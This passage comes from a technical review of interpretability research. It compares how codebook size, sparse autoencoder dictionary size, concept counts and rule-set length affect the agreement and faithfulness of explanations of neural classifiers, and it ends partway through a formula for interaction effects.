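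Santhirasekaram and colleagues acknowledge that needing such ablations makes their method less practical. The sweep for each dataset combines five sizes, three dimensions and three geometries, for a total of 45 surrogates. Using three seeds would raise the total to 135, and a new classifier would need a new set.

A stability test could not replace the sweep over codebook sizes. Adding noise to the images hardly changed these explanations, but it changed the heatmaps from four other methods much more. Some of this stability comes from quantisation itself, because a small change in an activation usually doesn't change which codebook entry is nearest. A codebook with only one entry would be perfectly stable, since every activation would map to that entry, but its explanations would be useless.

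### Codebooks divided by class

*Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization* divides its codebook equally among the classes, so fewer symbols are available for one decision than the codebook contains in total.

| Data | Classes | Entries in total | Entries per class (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clothing or drawings | 10 | 256 | 26 |
| Sound recordings | 50 | 1,024 | 20 |
| ImageNet photographs | 10 | 4,096 in each of two codebooks | 410 in each |

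The method decodes the symbols into an image that should show what the classifier relied on. To test this, the researchers ran the classifier on the decoded image. It chose the same class as before for 98.0% of digits, 81.3% of clothing items and 60.9% of drawings, averaged over three runs. All three tasks had ten classes and a codebook of 256 entries, so a codebook size that works for one task may not suit another.

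These percentages don't measure the symbols alone. For digits and drawings, the decoded image is a mask applied to the original picture, so details of the original can reach the classifier without passing through the codebook. The paper doesn't vary the codebook size. A sweep that trained a surrogate to predict the class from the selected entries would reveal little, because the classifier's prediction determines which section of the codebook the method uses. The same problem complicates the results of FAX. Ten entries, one per class, would be enough for the surrogate to agree with the classifier 100% of the time. A useful ablation would need a codebook that all the classes share.

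### One symbol for each text

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* uses a shared codebook of 400 entries to explain text classifiers. It compares codebook sizes on one network, RoBERTa, which sorts news stories into four topics. For each story, the researchers removed the assigned concept's direction from the activation and measured how the prediction changed. They ran each size with three seeds.

| Entries | Average change in confidence | Predictions that changed |
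|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.720 | 81.8% |
| 400 | 0.729 | 87.9% |
| 800 | 0.712 | 78.9% |

The peak at 400 is consistent with the argument that extra symbols can't lower the best possible agreement. This test measures the effect of removing one concept, which need not grow with the vocabulary.

This comparison is also weak evidence that 400 is the right number of entries. The training objective includes a term that keeps activations close to their codebook entries, normally with a weight of 0.25. Changing the weight to 0.10 or 0.50 reduced the share of changed predictions to 80.6% and 81.2% respectively, about as much as halving the codebook did. Starting from random entries reduced it to 80.1%. A different weight might suit 200 or 800 entries better, so a fair comparison would tune the other settings at each size. The researchers also note that 400 matches the number of clusters in an earlier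 method they compared against.

The method replaces codebook entries that have gone unused for 100 training steps. In tests on two newer language models, only one to three of the 400 entries ended up with no text assigned to them. Switching off replacement lowered the share of changed predictions for RoBERTa from 87.9% to 83.4%.

Since each explanation uses one entry and there are four topics, four entries could in principle reproduce every prediction. The other 396 are useful only if they distinguish between reasons for the same prediction. Some seem to do this. In one of the language models, baseball players and football teams had separate concepts, although both belong to the topic of sport. A rule based only on agreement would not require them to be separate.

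### When to stop adding symbols

A fixed threshold such as 90% can be lenient for one task and impossible for another. A surrogate trained on the original activations gives a better reference point. A codebook that reaches 88% has lost only 4 points if the surrogate reaches 92%, but 11 points if the surrogate reaches 99%, in which case a larger codebook may be worthwhile. The threshold should apply to the lower end of the margin of error, so that a lucky run doesn't pass.

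Another option is to stop where the curve levels off, for example at the smallest codebook whose average agreement is within one standard error of the best. This requires several seeds to estimate the standard error, and a range of sizes wide enough to include the part where the curve rises. If the smallest codebook tested has 256 entries and agreement is the same up to 4,096, the surrogate may need 256 entries or only 10. The horizontal axis should show the number of entries in use, since the curve can also level off because the added entries go unused.

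Neither rule accounts for whether people can read the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by asking 125 people to recognise concepts in images and use explanations to predict a classifier's output. Participants recognised an average of 71.7% of the concepts in each image when there were 8 to consider, but only 56.8% when there were 32. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts, whereas existing explanations used hundreds or thousands.

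Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of about 25 points, so 32 is only a rough limit. Explanations with 8 concepts also had a modest benefit. People who saw them predicted the classifier's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw example images. The concepts had familiar names, such as "bed" and "lamp", but codebook entries have no names until somebody studies them, so a comfortable limit for them may well be lower.

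By this standard, the codebooks in the tree are too large to read in full. The ones chosen for digits contain 164 symbols, and the smallest in the sweep contain 84. The tree partly solves this, because the surrogate predicts the class from the top level alone, which has only four symbols. But each of those combines many others, and a reader who can't recognise one in an image has to go down to the larger codebooks to find out what it means.

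## Accuracy and faithfulness as concept directions and sparse features are added

Accuracy and faithfulness sometimes rise steadily as a vocabulary of concept directions or sparse features grows, but they can also stay flat or get worse, even though a new direction or feature, unlike a new codebook entry, takes no activations away from the existing ones. The same method can improve steadily on one measure but not on another.

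### From 5 to 50 concepts per class

In their 2020 experiments with ICE, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of concepts per class from 5 to 50 in steps of 5 for k-means, PCA and NMF. Fidelity rose with the number of concepts, as did PCA's lead over NMF, and k-means had lower fidelity than both.

When a concept is added, PCA keeps its existing directions and adds the one that captures the most remaining variance. NMF has to find a new set of non-negative parts, while k-means only divides the activations into finer groups.

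Adding a PCA direction can increase the error in a class score, even though it can't worsen the fit to the activations used to find it. Suppose two missing directions would contribute 3 and −3 to the zebra score of some image. Leaving out both causes no error, but adding just one causes an error of 3. The curve for a single class can therefore dip even if the average over 1,000 classes rises.

Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the original classifier with the rebuilt one where accurate explanations are important, even though the rebuilt one is 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate with 30 or more concepts. The explanation would then match the new classifier exactly, at least for the step from concepts to classes.

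### Why SURF's curves are flatter

Kumar and Ahuja also increased the number of concepts per class, using SURF and the ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 categories. They recorded the errors in the scores and the probabilities.

| Method | Effect of adding concepts |
|---|---|
| CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP | little improvement, or larger errors, on at least one measure |
| Sparse autoencoder | errors fall at first, then go up and down |
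| MCD, HU-MCD | errors fall, then level off |

ICE improved with more concepts in Zhang and colleagues' sweep but not clearly in this one, largely because the earlier error measure covered only the true class, while SURF's covers all classes. Suppose extra concepts reduce the error in a zebra photograph's zebra score from 2 to 0 but leave an error of 3 in each of the other 100 scores. The true-class error falls to 0, but SURF's score error, averaged over all 101 scores, falls only from 2.99 to 2.97.

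The other errors may well persist, because extra concepts learned from pictures of cabs describe cabs in more detail, which doesn't necessarily help to calculate a zebra's cab score. CRAFT's numbers are also never negative, so no concept can count against a class, however many concepts there are.

MCD and HU-MCD derive concept importances from the last layer's weights, so each new concept can reproduce another part of that layer's calculation. Kumar and Ahuja recommend using the number of concepts at which the curve levels off. They consider the usual choices of 10 for ICE and 25 for ACE and CRAFT arbitrary.

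The ranking of the two best-behaved methods also changed over the sweep, which a comparison at a single number of concepts would have missed. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many.

### More symbols or a later layer

Lee and Vijayan (2024), in *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning*, varied the layer as well as the number of symbols. They studied four layers of ResNet-18, using 78 ImageNet classes:

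1. A segmentation model finds the region of the image that contains the object.
2. The method pools the region's activations into a 3 × 3 grid, which gives nine activations.
3. It compresses each activation to three numbers with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep similar items close together. K-means then groups the results, and each cluster centre is a symbol.
4. It counts how often each symbol occurs with each class in the training images and turns the counts into probabilities.
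5. For a new image, it averages the probabilities for the nine symbols and chooses the most likely class.

The table gives the accuracy of these predictions against the true labels.

| Layer | 500 symbols | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 0.218 | 0.219 | 0.230 | 0.229 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.280 | 0.283 |
| 3 | 0.431 | 0.472 | 0.478 | 0.486 | 0.480 |
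| 4 (latest) | 0.782 | 0.805 | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.819 |

Using five times as many symbols raised accuracy by 3.7 points in the last layer and by 1 point in the first, with small dips along the way. The choice of layer mattered far more, since layer 4 with 500 symbols was 30 points more accurate than layer 3 with 2,500. An analyst who wants symbols that predict the class directly should therefore try a later layer before adding more symbols.

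The symbols in an early layer may describe that layer well even if their accuracy is low, because the network still has most of its computation to do at that point and a table of counts can't replace it. The symbols in layer 1 do carry some information about the class, since their accuracy is above the 1.3% that guessing would give. A fairer test would rebuild the activations from the symbols and run the remaining layers on them.

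The curves could also be flat because of the surrogate. Compressing each activation to three numbers may lose information that extra clusters can't restore. Converting counts to probabilities also loses a lot of information, because it uses the exponential of each raw count. If a symbol occurs 40 times with tigers and 30 times with lions, the tiger gets a probability of about 0.99995. Each symbol in effect indicates a single class, so 78 symbols could be enough to cover every class, and the sweep may have started after most of the rise.

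Lee and Vijayan also used an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters by statistical fit. In the last two layers it reached their limit of 1,000, but many symbols were associated with the same class and looked redundant. The number of clusters that best describes the activations can evidently be larger than the number needed to predict the class.

### Dictionary size and active features

An analyst can vary a sparse autoencoder's dictionary size separately from the number of symbols, usually called features, that are active for one input. If both rose together in Kumar and Ahuja's sweep, its curve can't show which one caused the change.

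*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) varied them separately on a large version of CLIP. The next table gives the share of activation variance that the autoencoder reproduced with about 20 active features. The column headings give the dictionary's size relative to the number of dimensions in the activation.

| Layer | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× | 64× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
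| 11 | 74.7% | 75.0% | 75.1% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 73.5% |
| Last | 70.1% | 74.6% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 78.6% | 79.1% |

In the last layer, most of the improvement had occurred by the time the dictionary reached 4×, or about 3,000 features. In layer 11, a larger dictionary made almost no difference.

The researchers then kept the dictionary at 16× in the last layer and varied the number of active features. They also measured the similarity of the images that activate each feature, where 1 means identical.

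| Active features | Variance reproduced | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

The two experiments gave different results for the same size and sparsity (78.6% and 66.8%), so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Allowing more active features improved the reconstruction considerably, but each feature then responded to a more varied set of images. People are likely to notice this variety, because in a user study their choice of the more coherent of two sets of images matched the similarity score 79% of the time.

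*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports results for larger numbers of active features on a smaller version of CLIP. The unexplained variance was 13.8% with 64 active features, 11.6% with 128 and 2.4% with 256. The first two figures have standard deviations of about 2.5 points, so only the last improvement is clear. Unexplained variance was still falling after 128 features, which is already far more than a person could read for one decision.

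### Recovered performance

Because a close reconstruction can still change the output, researchers who study language models put it back into the model and measure the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next word a higher probability. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the result as

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

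where "loss with zeros" is the loss after replacing the whole activation with zeros. If the three losses are 10 with zeros, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 2 originally, the loss recovered is 7.6/8, or 95%. That sounds nearly perfect, but an increase of 0.4 in the loss means that the probability of the correct word typically falls by about a third. The score looks high partly because replacing an activation with zeros does so much damage.

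Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Each autoencoder had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, with 20 to 1,000 active at a time. Loss recovered rose with the number of active features and generally with the total number of features. The designs differed clearly with fewer than 100 active features, but most did about equally well with 100 to 500, so a comparison in that range would give little evidence about which design is better.

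Larger dictionaries were often worse at keeping each concept in its own small group of features. One reason is that they split general concepts into narrower ones. Another is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, an "animal" feature might stay inactive for zebras because the "zebra" feature already implies an animal, so one fewer feature needs to be active. A reader could then wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the zebra as an animal.

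Matryoshka autoencoders were the main exception. They train nested dictionaries, so a small group of features has to reconstruct the activation before the larger groups add detail. They recovered slightly less of the loss than the best designs but separated concepts better, and on Gemma this advantage grew with dictionary size. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 active features as a compromise between their measures. They gave every dictionary the same amount of training data, so the largest may have had too little.

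Vision studies often train a new classifier on the features instead. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, varied the number of active features from 4 to 256 in one autoencoder design and the strength of the sparsity penalty in others. The new classifier's accuracy held up across a wide range of settings with the network DINOv2 but fell with CLIP when the features were very sparse.

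At one setting, a classifier trained on CLIP's sparse features scored 81.9% on ImageNet, compared with 79.7% for one trained on the original activations. This shows that the features contain enough information for the task, but a faithful reconstruction should not improve accuracy. With DINOv2, the two classifiers had similar scores on ImageNet, at 83.8% and 83.2%, but behaved very differently on paintings, cartoons and other artistic images, where the one using sparse features scored 66.3% and the one using the original activations scored 75.2%.

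### Small reconstruction errors can mislead

The number of active features needed also depends on the network. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports results for 12 vision networks with about 30 active features each. The unexplained variance ranged from 3.0% for a version of SigLIP2 to 21.5% for a version of DeiT3.

An autoencoder that leaves very little variance unexplained may still miss much of the variance outside one dominant direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) describes a vision network in which an autoencoder with 32 active features left only 1.3% of the variance unexplained. But 96.2% of the variance lay along a single direction, which the autoencoder reproduced almost perfectly. It left 34.3% of the variance in the other directions unexplained, which came to only 1.3% of the total because those directions held just 3.8% of it.

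A classifier may depend on directions other than the dominant one. When an intervention on 50 neurons reduced the dominant direction's share to 4%, the total unexplained variance was 41.5%. A curve of total variance can therefore look flat and nearly perfect while the reconstruction misses a third of the content outside the dominant direction. Reporting the variance outside that direction, along with the error in the class scores, would reveal this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found, using artificial data whose true features were known, that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right symbols.

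### Concept bottlenecks and the number of effective concepts

Concept bottleneck models choose a class using only their own concept predictions. They replace a classifier instead of explaining an existing one. There is no surrogate to compare with the model because the concepts are part of its computation. But the concept predictions may carry information that the concepts' names don't suggest, a problem called leakage.

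Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC) to control for this. If the last layer has one weight for every pair of concept and class, then

NEC = (number of non-zero weights) / (number of classes)

A model's number of effective concepts (NEC) can be 5 even if the model has thousands of concepts, as long as each class uses five on average. Srivastava and colleagues lower the NEC by penalising non-zero weights during training, then remove the smallest remaining weights to reach the exact target NEC.

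### Random concepts

Accuracy needs this control because even random concepts can be enough to reproduce a classifier's score. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the zebra score is 3a₁ + a₂. Two arbitrary concepts have the values c₁ = a₁ + a₂ and c₂ = a₁ − a₂. Neither means anything, but 2c₁ + c₂ equals the zebra score exactly.

Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version. Let the activation have p numbers, let w be a class's weights on them, and let k concepts have random directions. With the best linear layer on top, the expected squared error in the class score is at most

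λ (1 − k/p) ‖w‖² when k < p, and 0 when k ≥ p

where λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. On average, k random directions capture a share k/p of the squared length of w. Once k reaches p, they span the whole space, and the last layer can undo the random mixing. For an activation of 512 numbers, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 reduce it to zero.

In the proof, each class can use every concept. With a low NEC, a class can use only a few, which makes random concepts less effective. The next table gives the accuracy at an NEC of 5 and the average accuracy over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. LF-CBM and VLG-CBM both get their concepts from a language model, but VLG-CBM also uses an object detector to find them in the images.

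| Data and feature extractor | Random: NEC 5 | Random: average | LF-CBM: NEC 5 | LF-CBM: average | VLG-CBM: NEC 5 | VLG-CBM: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 77.5% | 84.1% | 85.4% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 47.2% | 56.5% | 62.2% | 65.7% | 66.5% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 39.6% | 52.9% | 62.2% | 59.7% | 62.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 62.0% | 60.3% | 67.9% | 73.2% | 74.0% |
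| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 40.1% | 31.4% | 52.7% | 60.4% | 66.0% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 73.4% | 53.5% | 69.1% | 75.8% | 75.8% |

Accuracy with random concepts rises sharply as the NEC increases, and on CIFAR-10 it eventually comes close to the best result. High accuracy with many concepts is therefore poor evidence that the concepts are meaningful. At an NEC of 5, random concepts usually do much worse than the others. In the last row, however, five random concepts per class beat LF-CBM by 15 points and trail VLG-CBM by only 7, so a low NEC reduces leakage but evidently doesn't eliminate it.

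Showing readers only the top five concepts is also not enough to explain a model trained with many effective concepts. Srivastava and colleagues kept the five largest weights for each bird species and removed the rest. This changed 49% of LF-CBM's predictions, and 81% and 98% of the predictions of two other models. It changed only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions, but that model already used five concepts per class on average, so there was little to remove.

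### Later work on leakage

VLG-CBM's accuracy hardly changes with the NEC. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that this apparent strength comes from how VLG-CBM labels concepts. It assigns concepts to classes and then looks for each concept only in images of its assigned classes. If "red beak" is assigned to only one species, only photographs of that species can be labeled positive for it, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the species.

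With random words in place of the concepts, VLG-CBM still came close to the original classifier's accuracy on the bird photographs while using only one or two concepts per prediction. Labelling every concept across all the images instead lowered accuracy for both real concepts and random words, and accuracy again rose with the number of concepts.

De Santis and colleagues also replaced the NEC with the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each image and class, they multiply every concept's score by its weight, ignore the signs, and count the fewest concepts needed to reach 95% of the total. If five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first three make up 97%, so the count is 3. The NCC is the average count over images and classes. Unlike the NEC, it can stay low when a class uses many concepts across different kinds of picture, as long as each decision depends on a few.

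The paper's own model, M-CBM, takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on an existing classifier's activations. A language model names the concepts and labels sample images, and a new bottleneck learns from those labels. The average covers NCCs from 5 to 30.

| Data | Original classifier | M-CBM: NCC 5 | M-CBM: average | LF-CBM: NCC 5 | LF-CBM: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 58.1% | 71.1% |
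| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 62.2% | 69.1% |

On the bird photographs, M-CBM was clearly more accurate than random words at NCCs of 3 to 5 but similar at 10 or more, so its accuracy curve is useful only at low NCCs. De Santis and colleagues want such models to be interpretable approximations of the original classifier, but accuracy alone can't show that they are. For the birds, the two models' accuracies of 76.7% and 73.7% are compatible with their agreeing on anywhere from about 50% to 97% of the photographs.

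Leakage also varies between datasets. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found that VLG-CBM largely avoided it on one dataset but had 92% leakage on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) uses two tests that don't depend on counting concepts. One shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model, whose accuracy should then fall to chance. The other replaces the model's predicted concepts with their true values, which should help a model that relies on what the concepts mean. This replacement helped three of the four models tested but sharply reduced LF-CBM's accuracy, because its last layer had been using class information in the exact strength of each concept score that the true values lack.

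## Counting rules and interactions

For some explanations, size means the number of rules, conditions within those rules, or combinations of inputs that affect the score. An analyst usually can't set these numbers in advance because they result from the fitting procedure, so papers report them alongside accuracy and agreement.

### From filters to rules

A convolutional network contains filters, each of which scans an image for one kind of pattern and produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, turned the filters of a trained network into atoms, which are true-or-false statements that rules can combine:

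1. Run the training images through the network. For every filter and image, add up the absolute values in the feature map.
2. Average each filter's totals over the training images, and use the average as its threshold.
3. Mark a filter as true for an image if its total is above the threshold, and as false otherwise.
4. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's chosen class from these marks. Each path through the tree is a rule.
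5. Merge rules where possible. "A and B → street" and "A and not B → street" become "A → street".
6. Name each filter after looking at the ten images that activate it most.

One of the resulting rules is IF crowd AND NOT grass THEN street. This would be a poor rule in general, but the network only had to distinguish streets from desert roads and forest roads.

Townsend and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on each of the ten possible combinations of three road scene types out of five. Each rule set had 25 to 36 rules, with 127 to 197 conditions in total. These are three of the ten results on test images.

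| Scenes | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, forest road, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 | 127 |
| Desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 | 196 |
| Driveway, forest road, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 | 181 |

Given those two accuracies, the second rule set and its network could agree on anywhere from about 63% to 99.9% of images, so the rule set may not be the best match it appears to be. The paper plots agreement only as an average over many settings. It also shows three chosen images that the network and the rules misclassified in the same way, which isn't enough to establish how often this happens. In one of them, both classified a forest road with few trees as a desert road.

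Deeper trees raised accuracy and agreement but made the rule sets longer. Extracting rules from several layers at once lowered accuracy, and the number of conditions grew exponentially with each added layer.

### Shorter rule sets

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, changed the threshold and the rule learner. Their threshold for each filter is

threshold = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation

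Suppose a filter's values on four images are 4, 5, 7 and 8. ERIC's threshold is the mean, 6, which would make the filter true for two images. NeSyFOLD's threshold depends on the standard deviation, about 1.6, and comes to about 4.7. That would make the filter true for three images, so the two methods turn the same filter into different symbols.

The new rule learner, FOLD-SE-M, learns general rules with exceptions, such as "X flies if X is a bird and not a penguin". It orders the rules, and the first one that applies determines the class. Padalkar and colleagues also tried the method after further training with Elite BackProp, which makes each class depend on a few strongly responding filters. Each cell below gives agreement, accuracy and the number of conditions.

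| Data | Network accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 89%, 89%, 52 | 93%, 92%, 28 | 93%, 92%, 12 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 82%, 81%, 118 | 85%, 84%, 49 | 87%, 86%, 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | not reported, 90%, 127 | 94%, 92%, 26 | 92%, 91%, 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | not reported, 75%, 176 | 83%, 79%, 60 | 82%, 78%, 23 |
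| 5 rooms | 85% | 65%, 63%, 171 | 67%, 64%, 131 | 70%, 67%, 30 |
| 10 indoor scenes | 70% | 39%, 36%, 208 | 46%, 42%, 131 | 49%, 44%, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73%, 73%, 626 | 75%, 75%, 418 | 85%, 85%, 99 |

NeSyFOLD's rule sets are clearly shorter than ERIC's, but its lead in agreement is smaller than it appears from the published averages, which are 78% for NeSyFOLD and 70% for ERIC. ERIC's average leaves out two easier datasets. On the five datasets that both averages cover, ERIC reaches 70% and NeSyFOLD 73%, or 77% with Elite BackProp.

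The two methods also explained different networks, because ERIC's code is proprietary and Padalkar and colleagues had to copy its published results. On desert roads, driveways and highways, ERIC's rules were 8.6 points less accurate than its network and NeSyFOLD's were 10 points less accurate than its own, so NeSyFOLD's higher accuracy on these scenes may come from a better network.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says the reduction from Elite BackProp is often more than 60%, with no loss of accuracy or agreement. The table roughly supports this, with reductions above 60% on five of the seven datasets and drops in accuracy and agreement of at most 2 points. But the extra training changes the network, so the shorter rules don't explain the original one.

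### What thresholding loses

Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, separated the loss caused by the thresholds from the loss caused by the surrogate. They first kept the last hidden layer's continuous values and assigned each image to the class whose weights were nearest to those values. On 100,000 ImageNet test images, these assignments agreed with VGG16 on 94.5% and with ResNet152V2 on 99.9%, but with the small network MobileNetV1 on only 57.5%. Measuring nearness by angle instead of distance reduced agreement with ResNet152V2 to 31.4%, even though no values had yet been converted to symbols.

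They applied thresholds only after this step. A good threshold was hard to find for neurons with ReLU, a common activation function whose output is never negative, because no value clearly means "absent". Neurons with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, suited thresholding better.

Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, tried to avoid the loss by training filters to be nearly binary from the start. They assigned 5 or 20 filters to each class and added a training term that pushes those filters towards 1 for images of that class and towards 0 for other images. The table gives averages over the same seven datasets.

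| Training | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Agreement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 90% | 78% | 80% | 36 |
| Most active filters assigned to each class | 89% | 86% | 87% | 24 |
| Random filters assigned to each class | 90% | 87% | 87% | 17 |
| Random filters, no training of the network's own class predictions | 26% | 79% | 24% | 14 |
| Random filters, no thresholds during training | 81% | 61% | 60% | 12 |

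The third row is the best result, with higher agreement than Elite BackProp and fewer than half as many conditions. In the fourth row, the network's predictions were no better than guesses, yet the rules were right 79% of the time. A rule learner could hardly have done this by imitating the network, so it almost certainly learned from the true labels. ERIC's decision tree, by contrast, learns from the network's predictions.

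Rules learned from true labels may agree with the network mainly because both are good at the task. On the three-room data, the network in the third row was right on 94% of images and the rules on 95%. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 89% of images. The observed agreement was 95%, which suggests that they share some mistakes, but it is only about 6 points higher.

The assigned filters are also questionable as concepts. A filter that fully met its training target would be active for every picture of a bathroom and no other picture. A rule using it would amount to "it is a bathroom because the bathroom detector is on". Heat maps showed that such filters respond to toilets and sinks, so they aren't meaningless, but the rules for the 43 traffic sign classes needed only 43 conditions, one per class.

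### Rules in place of the network's last layer

In *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) extended the approach to vision transformers, which have no filters that detect local patterns. They replaced the last layer with 128 new neurons and trained the neurons' outputs to be sparse, nearly binary and similar for images of the same class. FOLD-SE-M then learned rules from the rounded outputs.

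On the same seven datasets, the rules had an average accuracy of 98%, compared with 93% for an ordinary vision transformer. Each dataset needed about 10 rules with 12 conditions on average. Padalkar and Gupta don't report agreement. The rules replace the original classification layer, so there are no original predictions to compare them with. The rules don't explain the ordinary transformer either. On ten indoor scenes, the rules were right 94% of the time and the transformer 76%, so the two could agree on at most 82% of images.

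The names of the conditions were less reliable than the accuracy. In one rule set for three rooms, a neuron named "bed" did respond to beds, but the other two neurons responded to mixtures of things. The rules were:

1. IF bed THEN bedroom.
2. IF NOT (water cooler, tray, refrigerator or range) THEN bathroom.
3. IF refrigerator THEN kitchen.

The second rule applies only when the first has failed, which is why it seems absurd on its own. Each rule in an ordered list implicitly requires every rule above it to have failed, so counting only the written conditions understates how many a reader must check to follow a decision. With 43 rules of one condition each and equally common classes, a reader checks an average of 22 conditions per image.

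### Rules about the arrangement of concepts

A list of parts can't distinguish a face from a picture in which the mouth and an eye have swapped places. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, proposed a method called CoReX that adds spatial relations to the rules:

1. Calculate how much each filter in the last convolutional layer contributed to the class score, and keep the most relevant filters.
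2. Find the region of the image that each of these filters responded to.
3. Record how the regions relate to one another, for example that one is to the right of another.
4. Search for rules that cover the images the network puts in the target class and exclude the others. CoReX uses inductive logic programming for this, a technique that learns logical rules from examples and background facts.

One rule classifies an object as a teapot rather than a vase if it has a spout to the right of a handle. This rule covers only teapots that face right, so the rule set needs other rules too.

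Finzel and colleagues calculate fidelity with the formula for agreement, using the rules as the surrogate. Fidelity ranged from 98.6% to 100% over ten experiments.

Those scores are less informative than they look, because Finzel and colleagues seem to have scored each rule set on the images it was learned from. Some experiments used images that were new to the network, but the rules for those experiments were learned from the same new images. The rule learner runs until it has covered every example, and when an example fits no general rule, it can store that example as a special case. It can therefore score nearly 100% on its own examples without finding a general rule.

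The masking experiment is better evidence. Finzel and colleagues first switched off the filters that fell below the relevance cut-off, then also those named in the rules. They measured the network's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds. The table shows six of the ten experiments.

| Classes and images | Filters named in rules | F1, irrelevant filters off | F1, named filters also off |
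|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and rearranged faces, training | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Normal and rearranged faces, new | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women and men, training | 10 | 0.991 | 0.944 |
| Women and men, new | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots and vases, training | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cancerous and healthy tissue, new | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The rules for faces clearly include filters that the network relies on. For teapots and tissue, the network does just as well without the filters in their rules, either because the rules include the wrong filters or because other filters can do the same job. The experiment had no control that switched off the same number of filters chosen at random from the relevant ones, so even the drop for faces may partly reflect the loss of 31 or 44 useful filters of any kind. Switching filters off also doesn't test the relations, since it removes a part instead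 of moving it.

One rule for recognising women relied on an artefact at the image border. When Finzel and colleagues prohibited it, the learner found new rules that covered all the earlier examples except one outlier. Two rule sets with different concepts therefore matched the same network almost equally well.

### Rules about molecules

*Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* (Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues, 2021) uses description logic, a formal language for defining classes of things, such as "a compound that has some nitrogen dioxide in its structure". The paper's network predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, with 85% accuracy.

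A learning program searches for definitions that fit the molecules the network classifies as mutagenic and exclude the rest. When the program uses whole molecules, its definitions describe which inputs lead to which predictions. It can also use only the atoms and bonds that another tool, GNNExplainer, has marked as important to the network. Himmelhuber and colleagues treat definitions learned this way as an account of the network's inner workings, which is justified only if GNNExplainer correctly marks the parts that matter to the network.

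To explain one prediction, the method checks which definitions the molecule satisfies and lists the chemical facts that prove it. Average fidelity ranged from 64% to 100% across the explanations and differed between the network's right and wrong predictions, which a single overall average would have hidden. Fidelity is meant to measure how close an explanation is to the network's internal decision process, so these percentages can't be compared with the agreement figures for ERIC or CoReX.

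### Interactions between inputs

A rule learner has to search for combinations of conditions. Another approach calculates the effect of every combination directly from the network's outputs and treats each combination with a considerable effect as a symbol. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) examines this approach.

Take an input x with n variables, such as the words of a sentence or the parts of an object. For any set T of variables, let v(T) be the network's score when it receives the variables in T unchanged and a fixed masking value in place of all the others. The interaction effect of a set S is

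I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set ∅ and S itself. For one and two variables this gives

I({1}) = v({1}) − v(∅)

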